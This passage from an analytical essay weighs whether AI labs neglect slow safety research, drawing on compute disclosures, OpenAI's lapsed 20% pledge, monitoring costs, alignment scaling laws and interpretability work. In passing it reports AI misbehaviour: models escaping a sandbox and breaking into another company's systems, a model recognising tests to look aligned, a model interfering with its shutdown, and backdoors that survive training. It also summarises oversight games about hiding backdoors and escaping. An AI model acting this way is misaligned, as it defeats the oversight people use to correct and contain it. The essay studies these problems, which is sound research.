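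Listed companies can also do better research than private ones. Acharya and Xu, two finance economists, compared listed US companies with similar private ones. In industries that depend on outside finance, the listed companies produced more patents, and their patents were more novel and of higher quality. In industries where companies mostly pay for investment from their own profits, the two groups did not differ significantly. The results held up under several methods of accounting for the fact that companies choose whether to list.

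This is compatible with Bernstein's result. He estimated how listing affects a company that lists because the market was favourable, whereas Acharya and Xu compared companies that were already public or private. A listed company may lose some of its best inventors and still do better research than a private rival that can't raise enough money. In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), Bernstein describes the overall effect as ambiguous in theory, since a listing brings both capital and pressure. AI labs depend heavily on outside money, which makes them more like the industries where Acharya and Xu found a benefit.

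Better measurement can also make companies look less short-sighted. When Arora and colleagues allowed for newcomers, the estimated decline in articles among companies that publish fell by about half, from close to 40% a decade.

### What carries over to AI labs

The cancer study's lesson for AI labs about early measurements depends on drug regulation. A drug company can't sell a drug until a trial has shown that it works, so an early measurement that shortens the trial is worth a lot of money. No regulator requires comparable proof that an AI model is aligned. A new measure of alignment would make safety research easier for a lab to judge, but would not by itself bring in revenue. It would therefore probably increase safety research by less than early measurements increased research on blood cancers.

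The patent clock applies less well to AI labs, which rely more on secrecy and on staying ahead than on patents. A similar bias can still arise if a safety method keeps working on later models and other labs can copy it. Most of the benefit then arrives after the lab has stopped gaining any advantage from the method, much as a drug keeps helping patients after its patent expires. The bias doesn't arise if a method takes nine months to develop and works only on a model that the lab will replace after a year. The lab gets just three months of use from it, but everyone else's benefit is just as short, so the lab has no special reason to neglect it.

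Fast growth makes labs resemble the drug companies that received a windfall only if the labs are free to spend the money. A lab that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute may behave like a company short of cash despite enormous revenue, because one bad year could leave it unable to pay. It would then have the same reason as a cash-poor drug company to avoid projects that might fail. It is hard to tell from outside whether the leading labs are in this position.

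A Chinese-language essay in Caixin (2019) argues that technology companies would not bring back the great corporate laboratories by hiring data scientists and machine-learning experts. Managing long-term research inside a profit-seeking company would remain very difficult, it argues, though quick gains from improving auctions or advertising might hide the problem for a while. The essay predates ChatGPT. AI labs have since built a large new market from their own research, which the essay considered rare, but much of that research produced results that a lab could test quickly and sell.

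A more basic difficulty is that there are only a handful of leading AI labs, so one chief executive's decision could matter more than any average tendency. Each of these studies found a tendency across hundreds or thousands of companies, and many individual companies and even whole industries went the other way. Drug and energy companies, for example, published more articles while others published fewer.

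Some of those executives say that safety is their purpose, which few of the companies in these studies would have said about basic science. The publicly funded cancer trials may be a better comparison, because public agencies were not trying to make a profit. The agencies avoided slow trials less than companies did, but still ran fewer slow trials than quick ones. Leaders who care about safety might reduce the neglect of slow research without ending it. Their influence also depends on keeping researchers who share their aims, and a stock-market listing could make that harder.

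## How much AI labs spend on safety research

AI labs whose executives call safety their purpose rarely publish what they spend on it. In 2023, OpenAI promised a share of its compute to safety research, but it has never published figures showing whether it kept the promise. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed its actual share for a single week. The rest of the evidence comes from former employees, journalists and people who count publications, and these sources measure different things.

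### One week at Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work between July 13 and July 20. It estimated the safety share at about 12% in research driven by AI itself. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company reported compute because it shows where developers put their effort and because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

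Josh You estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter. In 2025, research took about 60% of the company's compute spending. If that share still held in July, the 6% of research compute that went to safety work was worth roughly $28 million for the week, or $1.4 billion at an annual rate. That is more than three times Anthropic's total compute spending in 2023. If research had fallen to 40% of compute spending, the annual figure would be a little under $1 billion.

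Anthropic's safety researchers seem to rely heavily on AI agents, relative to the rest of their compute. If agents used a fifth of all research compute, for example, safety's 12% share of that fifth would account for 2.4 points of its 6% overall share, and its share of the other four-fifths would be only 4.5%. This is mildly reassuring, given the worry that AI tools help capability research more than safety research. But large training runs probably fill much of the remaining compute and lower safety's share there, and the amount of compute that agents use is a poor guide to how useful their work is.

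### Where the boundary falls

Anthropic counted work with mixed purposes as capability research, which lowers its safety share. Suppose a lab gives 6% of its research compute to pure safety work and another 10% to projects that make models both safer and more useful. It could accurately report 6%, 16% or something in between.

Choosing the lowest figure for safety spending makes sense if the aim is to slow AI down. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes rules for limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models. A company under such a limit would be tempted to relabel its capability research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather overcount that research than miss some of it. They also concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track exactly which work improves capabilities. A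 rule built for this purpose will tend to understate what a lab spends on safety.

Anthropic also left out misuse classifiers, which are models that check conversations for dangerous requests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example that shows how much this can matter. A company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is safety research, it takes about 6% of the company's research compute. Counting the classifiers as safety research too raises the share to 11%.

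A single week may also be unusual. A safety team that uses 6 units of compute every week has a 6% share when the whole lab uses 100 units for research, but a 10% share when the lab uses 60. Anthropic published no earlier week for comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the share is rising or falling. The company said it would expect the numbers to shift if labs agreed to slow down together.

Safety's share of a lab's compute may be well below its share of the lab's effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If a fifth of a lab's researchers worked on safety and each used a quarter as much compute as a capability researcher, safety would account for about 6% of the compute. A lab where safety has a low share of compute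 could therefore be giving its safety team far too little compute or as much as the team asks for.

Anthropic compiled these figures itself and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for independent auditors to verify such disclosures at every frontier company.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the newly announced Superalignment team, which had those four years to solve the problem.

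The words "secured to date" limited the promise to a fixed amount, while the company's total compute kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had one unit of compute in the first year and its supply then tripled every year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of how fast its compute spending grows. If the company reserved a fifth of the original unit each year, the safety share would have shrunk as follows.

| Year after the promise | Total compute | Reserved for alignment | Share |
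|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Second | 3 | 0.2 | 6.7% |
| Third | 9 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| Fourth | 27 | 0.2 | 0.7% |

Over the four years, the reserved compute comes to 2% of the total. If OpenAI's promise meant a fifth of the original unit only once, spread over the whole period, the share would be 0.5%. A promise of 20% of all compute in every year would have reserved ten times as much as the reading in the table.

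*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute never came close to 20%. The company had also never decided how to calculate the 20%. TechCrunch reported similar refusals.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in the middle of that month, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic soon after.

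Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then defended its safety record but didn't say how much compute the team had received. After a group of US senators asked that summer about the promise, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

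That version drops the original's limit to compute already secured, which makes it sound more generous, but it also covers any kind of safety work, including work OpenAI would have needed for its products anyway. OpenAI maintained that it had never meant the compute for one team alone. The 2023 announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute, but it promised the compute for aligning superintelligent systems, not for safety in general.

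OpenAI has since disbanded two more groups with related duties. In October 2024 it disbanded a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI, and in February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Neither was mainly a technical research group, so their closure is weak evidence about research spending.

The refusals came when keeping the promise would have taken the largest share of OpenAI's compute. If the assumptions in the table are roughly right, a fifth of the original compute was still a fifth of everything the company had in the first year. By waiting until the fourth year, it could have delivered all four years' compute at once with about 3% of that year's supply. A manager short of chips in 2024 might have thought this sensible, but the researchers had four years to solve the problem and could not spend three of them waiting for compute.

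This episode is the closest thing to direct evidence of crowding out, because OpenAI set a target in advance and reportedly missed it. But it doesn't identify the cause. Leike blamed products, and in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI needed chips to serve a fast-growing number of ChatGPT users as well as to train models. The reports also leave out how often OpenAI refused capability teams' requests. If every team received half of what it asked for, the alignment team faced a general shortage rather than a bias against its work. The evidence for crowding out would be much stronger if OpenAI mainly refused requests for work that would take years to judge.

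### Staff and publications

The leading labs do not publish regular counts of their safety staff either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the company once had about 30 people working on the safety of AI as capable as humans, and that departures had cut the number to about 16. This is one former employee's estimate, and it doesn't include people who worked on misuse or the safety of current products. The drop fits the reports that the team was neglected, but resignations by researchers who distrusted the company's leaders would also have reduced the number, even if their posts were still funded.

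Google DeepMind's main team for technical work on extreme AI risks reported in 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, a total of about 90%. The team didn't give its size or say how fast the rest of the company had grown. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published the share of their compute that goes to safety research. For Meta and xAI, there is also no usable public count of safety researchers.

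Publications are easier to count than people. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. He had a language model estimate the probability that each title concerned safety, capabilities or something else, and then rounded the safety probability to yes or no. He then plotted a smoothed curve of each company's safety share over time.

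The results did not match the companies' reputations. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally. However, his 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly overlapped, and he called the link between publications and actual research dubious.

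Several features of the method could produce these trends without any change in research. When Finke posted a copy to a forum, commenters pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which he had not searched. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing there over the years, the share of safety posts on the main blog would fall even if the company published more safety research than before. Finke himself suggested that teams working on products such as Claude Code may have begun to publish more. Rounding also causes errors, because ten posts that each had a 45% chance of being about safety count as no safety posts instead of four or five.

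Secrecy is a bigger problem, and it makes labs look more devoted to safety than they are. One commenter noted that labs rarely share research that would improve frontier models. Suppose a lab publishes 10% of its 90 capability projects and 80% of its 10 safety projects. Safety will make up 47% of its publications (eight of 17) but only 10% of its projects. If the lab starts publishing only 5% of its capability projects, the safety share of its publications will rise to 64%. This could explain OpenAI's apparent improvement. Google DeepMind's count has the opposite bias, because the company also publishes a lot of science unrelated to frontier language models.

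Finke also said that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind reported more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay, but it bears more directly on the question than the count does, because it concerns requests that managers refused.

### The cost of watching models at work

Labs spend some of their safety money on running safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company will not pass this cost on to customers. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in OpenAI's old promise. If the monitored work made up a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring it would add 5% to the total, and none of that would fund alignment research.

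OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold because of two events. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of cyber risk. The delay may have cost more than the monitoring, but no figure for safety's share of compute would include it.

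IT之家 reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and found that its real-time monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check. People look at the 50 or so of these with the highest priority. IT之家 does not give the cost of either system.

Monitoring produces quick, visible results, which slow research does not, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks of an incident that outsiders could see. The speed of that decision also weakens the claim that competition leaves no room for safety spending. Under Greenblatt's formula, monitoring all of a lab's research at this cost, without buying more chips, would slow its capability progress by about 8%, while doubling a 6% safety share would slow it by 3%. OpenAI monitors only its riskiest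 work, so its slowdown is probably smaller than 8%, but a company that accepts such an overhead could probably afford more safety research too.

### What a share of 6% can establish

Each of the three views can explain Anthropic's 6%, because the figure measures only what the company spent, not what it would have spent in other circumstances. Managers might have given safety 15% if they had found its returns as easy to forecast as those of a training run. Anthropic might instead have funded every good safety proposal it received, with compute it could afford only because scaling had brought in so much money. Or it might have wanted to spend more on safety but held back for fear of falling behind OpenAI.

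A lab that spends something like a billion dollars a year on compute for safety has not stopped doing safety research. The figure also makes it hard to argue that safety work takes up enough of Anthropic's compute to seriously slow capability research. But the total alone can't show whether quick safety projects are displacing slow ones.

More weeks of the same data would help a little. If the safety share fell whenever a rival released a strong model and recovered afterwards, competition would look like the main cause. The other explanations would become more plausible if the share also stayed low between releases. A record of proposals that managers turned down would be far more useful, because it could show whether a safety project with a good chance of success had lost its chips to a capability experiment that researchers considered less promising. No lab has published such a record.

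### Results instead of spending

Another way to judge a safety budget is by its results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed whether misalignment in the company's models could lead to catastrophe, and rated the risk low. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment researchers already know about should do little harm, and that they are unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It adds that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

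In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had argued. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

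It matters why the risk is rated low, because capability is the part that Anthropic is working hardest to change. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. The chances of these, each conditional on the ones before it, are 2%, 50% and 50% at one lab and 50%, 10% and 10% at another, so both labs face a risk of 0.5%. Once their models are certain to be capable enough, the risk rises to 25% at the first lab and 1% at the second. These numbers are invented, but Jurkovic and colleagues' reasons for accepting the low rating place Anthropic closer to the first lab than someone who saw only the rating would guess.

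The rating for this risk has also got worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that it was previously "very low". The commentary also mentions that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to stop people from using its models for chemical and biological weapons. The company took most of a year to notice the gap, which shows that spending money on a safeguard does not guarantee that it works.

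Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader pilot study from earlier in the year, examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google and Meta have let outsiders study the dangers of their internal agents, but neither has disclosed what it spends on safety research.

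The October review gives good reason to doubt that Anthropic's safety research has kept up with its models. It is harder to say whether a larger budget would have helped. Moving a few percent of research compute to the safety researchers might have produced better evidence by August if they lacked compute or staff. But if nobody yet knows how to rule out hidden misalignment, the extra resources might have gone to more tests that a misaligned model could also pass.

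## Whether progress in safety research can be measured

More tests of that kind would give a safety team results to show at a budget review, but little evidence that its model was safe. If researchers could forecast what extra safety work would achieve, as engineers can for a training run, managers could compare the two directly. Labs would then probably spend more on safety, if the view that predictable returns crowd out safety research is right.

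### The effort needed to keep a model safe

The most direct attempt at such a forecast dates from October. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, picks one kind of failure, such as telling users what they want to hear, and sets a target, such as failing at most 10% of the time. He defines the alignment burden B as the training examples or compute that a given method needs to bring a model of size N to the target, and proposes that

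B(N) = a·N^α

The exponent α works like b, which earlier linked the need for safety research to a lab's compute, except that each α covers only one kind of failure. If α = 0.6, for example, correcting the failure in a model ten times larger takes about four times the effort. If the budget grows in proportion to model size, the share spent on correcting that failure then falls by about 60%.

Canale registered his analysis plans before he looked at the results. His first study used data from another group, which had trained small text classifiers to resist manipulated inputs. The compute needed to cut the attackers' success rate to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). This compute was about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. But the training recipe also changed with model size, which may have made the exponent look too low.

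In the second study, Canale trained small corrective add-ons for Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but only up to 14 billion for the backdoor tests. The table gives the exponents for compute and the wide intervals on which he based his verdicts.

| Failure | Target rate | Exponent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false answer | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
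| Choosing power-seeking or similar answers | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | No estimate | Undetermined |

The first two results are encouraging but fragile. The largest model gave false answers only 12% of the time before any correction, compared with 53% for the smallest, so there was much less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting error, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. For power-seeking answers, leaving out the two smallest models raised the exponent from 0.48 to 0.71. All of these tests used two-choice questions, which are very different from the tasks an AI agent does.

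The backdoor results matter more for advanced AI. Canale trained each model to give a hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger, then tried to train the behavior away. 128 to 256 examples were enough at every model size when they included the trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Correcting a failure can take few examples once someone has found it, but Canale's figures don't include the work of finding it.

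Forecasts from small models can also be too low. Suppose a lab corrects two failures. Correcting the first takes 90 units of effort at the starting model size, and this effort grows with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Correcting the second takes 10 units and has an exponent of 1.2. Over the first tenfold increase in size, the total effort grows with an apparent exponent of 0.65. Extrapolating from that exponent, a model a thousand times larger than the first would need 87 times the effort, but it would actually need 427 times. Canale proves that extrapolating such a fit always gives too low a forecast if the total is a sum of power laws with different exponents.

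Even a reliable law of this kind would let managers forecast a cost, whereas a scaling law for loss lets them forecast an improvement. A manager who learned that α was 0.6 might cut safety's share of the budget, because a smaller share could meet the same target. Better measurement would bring safety more money only if it showed that the lab was falling short of a target its managers already wanted to meet.

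### Failures that the score misses

Canale also built a toy model of a lab that corrects every failure it detects. The lab's observed alignment, the share of detected failures it has handled, is therefore always 100%. If it has corrected 100 failures and missed 25, its true alignment is 80%. If the corrected failures then double while the missed ones quadruple, true alignment falls to 67%, but observed alignment stays at 100%. An audit that found 80% of the missed failures would lower the estimate to 71%, which is still too high.

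In Canale's own version, true alignment falls from 90% to 48% as the model grows. He stresses that this drop is a result of his assumption that undetected failures grow fastest, not a forecast.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with that recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. This only partly suppressed the recognition, so the true rate may have been higher. A manager who rewarded the alignment team for the original score would have been partly rewarding the model's ability to recognise tests.

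### Forecasting how well AI can supervise AI

Labs may have to rely on weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones once people can't check the work themselves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to forecast how well this would go. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to catch or prevent misconduct and a Houdini tries to get away with it. Each model received a rating in each role, on the Elo scale familiar from chess, so that

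P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two ratings. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability. In debates, where the Guard is the judge, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about hiding backdoors in computer code, ability helped the attackers much more than the inspectors. More capable attackers did better because they were more likely to write backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

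One proposal is to supervise in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose the supervisor (the Guard) and the model it checks are evenly matched at equal ability, and both ratings rise point for point with ability. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, the single step succeeds 50% of the time and both smaller steps succeed 58% of the time, but adding more steps lowers the chance again.

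Engels and colleagues estimated that, for a gap of 400 points in general ability, supervision in steps would succeed 52% of the time in debate, 14% in Mafia (a party game about hidden identities), 10% for backdoors and 9% in a simulated escape from a lab. These curves are closer than Canale's to a return on investment, because a lab could use them to estimate how much a stronger supervisor would help. But the lab would first have to know which game resembles its own problem, since the estimated success rate varies more than fivefold between games. The games are also artificial. A model that plays an escaping AI in a story may not be able to escape, and real debaters might collude against the judge.

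### Safety scores that rise with scale

Some safety measures are easy to forecast because they partly measure general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capabilities score, then checked how closely safety benchmark results correlated with it across models. About half correlated strongly with general capability and training compute. The correlation was high for benchmarks of alignment, truthfulness and the supervision of stronger systems, and fairly low for bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). It was negative for sycophancy and the risk of helping to build weapons, so more capable models tended to do worse on these.

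A lab can raise its score on a benchmark of the first kind without doing any safety research. The improvement may be real, since a model that knows more will repeat fewer falsehoods. But a manager who wants a higher score could reasonably pay for a larger model, so measuring safety this way would strengthen the case for scaling.

Researchers have since tried to separate the two. Ren and colleagues built MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model states what it believes separately from whether its beliefs are correct. Canale summarises the results as showing that accuracy improves with scale but honesty does not, and recommends reporting safety trends both before and after adjusting for capability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes scoring a model's written reasoning on whether a person can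 follow it and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. A lab could use the score to see whether a change in training had made the reasoning harder to monitor. Emmons and colleagues caution that the score can't replace tests against a model trying to evade its monitors.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability had a measure of its own, and researchers spent years improving it before they found out how little it told them. At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a list of thousands of numbers. People can't read concepts off the individual numbers, because each plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the simplest version, training minimises

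reconstruction error + λ × (total strength of the entries used)

The error is the difference between the original list and the one rebuilt from the dictionary. A higher λ favours using fewer entries. Researchers hoped each entry would match a concept people recognise, such as deception.

This seemed likely to provide something like the loss curve of capability research. As soon as training ended, a team could compare two designs by how accurately each rebuilt the original with the same number of entries. In an April 2024 update, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer models, said its two main goals were studying the basic science of sparse autoencoders and scaling them to larger models.

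Nobody knew how good the reconstruction had to be for the method to be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team tested the method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, some of which included jailbreaks (instructions meant to get past a model's safeguards). They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers fitted directly to labelled examples. They trained both on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

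The probe was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks unlike those in its training data. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 entries worked on jailbreaks like those in training but did clearly worse on new ones, and further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice that formatting alone partly distinguished the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

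Sparse autoencoders also did badly in other tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that adding autoencoders to simple methods did not consistently improve results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, of which the autoencoders recovered only 9%. The reconstruction score seems to have been like a poor surrogate endpoint in a cancer trial, quick to measure but only loosely connected to the outcome people cared about.

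Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the jailbreak task was a poor test. He argued that even an autoencoder that found every concept perfectly might not detect harmful requests better than a probe, so the result showed the limits of interpretability in general more than those of autoencoders. The DeepMind team answered that it had changed its mind because of several failed applications. Both sides agreed that researchers should choose practical tests more carefully, though this is hard before anyone knows what a method is good for.

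### The turn to checkable problems

Smith and colleagues said their team would give basic research on autoencoders lower priority. By December 2025, Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. They now start from a goal that matters for safety and choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. In one such test, some researchers give a model a hidden goal and others try to discover it.

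The team also puts time limits on open-ended exploration. It aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and recommends no more than one extension for a project that still has no proxy task. It tries the simplest methods first. For example, when a Gemini model interfered with its own shutdown, the researchers read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

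This is a shift towards measurable work within safety research, but Nanda and colleagues don't describe any pressure from managers. They changed direction because of disappointing results and new opportunities as AI improved. A protected safety budget wouldn't have prevented the change, which may well have been the right decision. The field's earlier growth also counts against a simple version of the crowding-out argument. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, notes that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, although it had no trusted test of its usefulness.

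Critics fear that the new approach will leave too little research aimed at basic understanding. One commenter on the team's post argued that researchers can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked how Newton or Darwin would have fared if required to do so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that work aimed at a metric displaces work that produces understanding. Nanda and colleagues concede that they may be sacrificing breakthroughs for quick wins, and want part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work. But they expect the field to do too much of it anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

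*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the original goal. Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He also says that ambitious work does have measures of progress. His team can now explain a simple behaviour with about half a dozen small components, where a 2022 study of a similarly complex behaviour needed more than two dozen much larger ones. But his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, so the comparison with work on existing models is imperfect.

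Gao also describes how measurement can discourage rigour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones that can show progress. Anyone who adopts a somewhat stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. Funding interpretability by its scores would make this worse. The DeepMind team's two-week limit, like any early review, may also end projects that need months of preparation.

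So far, some labs use one approach and some use the other. A third camp thinks the whole field has had too much support. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort have produced no insight into how AI behaves. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Sonnet 4.5 case later that year.

### Which topics labs choose

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for neglected topics by sorting 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on human feedback made up 39% of the papers. Interpretability was second at 24%, followed by robustness to unusual inputs (13%) and safety evaluations (11%).

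They then asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. They named three topics that companies had published few papers on and had little incentive to pursue, and expected research on several others to grow. Nobody seems to have repeated the count, so the last column of the table is based on individual examples.

| Topic | Papers | Prediction in 2024 | Since then |
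|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 | Companies would remain reluctant | Looks wrong |
| Safety when AI systems interact | 0 | Some barriers would remain | Unclear |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 | Companies would remain reluctant | Unclear |
| Control (safeguards that work even if a model is misaligned) | 0 | Some growth | Looks right |
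| Safety research assisted by AI | Not counted | Significant growth | Looks right |

The monitoring systems that OpenAI and Anthropic now run on their own AI agents are a form of control. Delaney and colleagues expected bad publicity and legal worries to deter companies from working on model organisms, although they thought Anthropic might continue. But Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose models built to deceive as one of their next subjects, and the hidden-goal test is another example of this work. Companies probably pursue it because researchers know what they planted in a model, so they can score a method by whether it finds what they planted. If so, the topic grew because researchers gained a quick way to test their methods, which fits the revised crowding-out argument.

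Delaney and colleagues also expected companies' work within the largest category to shift towards refinements of RLHF, which bring quick benefits, and away from more speculative methods such as debate. The multitask pay model predicts this kind of displacement, but a count of papers can't establish it. Companies leave some research unpublished, and the method of selecting papers missed some of DeepMind's work on interacting AI systems. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that its values and history might explain this better than commercial incentives do.

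AI assistance may now push safety research further towards what can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers reduced ten known alignment failures. The result covers only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing such research are likely to produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody detects, even if they aren't trying to sabotage it.

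The shift between capability and safety research that Greenblatt's formula implied could therefore also happen within a safety team. If the team starts with an equal split between measurable and exploratory projects, and AI tools favour the measurable ones as strongly as in the earlier example, the exploratory share falls to 37.5%. Exploratory research would lose a quarter of its compute even if the lab did not change its total safety budget.

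## Protected research budgets in other industries

Protecting a safety team's total compute would not stop such a shift, so it matters who decides how to spend the protected budget and how soon they expect results. A medical charity, a British regulator and a group of American utilities have each reserved money for research with slow or uncertain results, under very different rules.

### Rewarding success that comes late

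Paying researchers for each year's results can discourage exploratory research, even if the employer wants more of it. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, works out what an employer should do instead. In his model a researcher works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The familiar method has a known chance of success, p. The new method looks worse at the start, with an estimated chance of q₀, but one success would raise the estimate to q₁, which is above p. The new method is worth trying if

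q₀ ≥ p − p(q₁ − p)/(1 + q₁ − p)

The last term is the loss worth accepting in the first period in order to learn about the new method.

Suppose the familiar method works half the time. The new one has a 40% chance of being good, meaning it works 90% of the time; otherwise it works 10% of the time. Its estimated chance of success is 42% at first and 79% after one success. Under the formula, such a method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is above 39%. A researcher who tries this one, and goes back to the familiar method after a failure, will average 1.04 successes over the two periods, compared with 1 with the familiar method alone.

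The employer sees the results but not which method produced them. Suppose that either method costs the researcher $10,000 worth of effort per period, and that a researcher who makes no effort still succeeds a quarter of the time. Manso's formulas give the least the employer can pay to get the researcher to choose each method.

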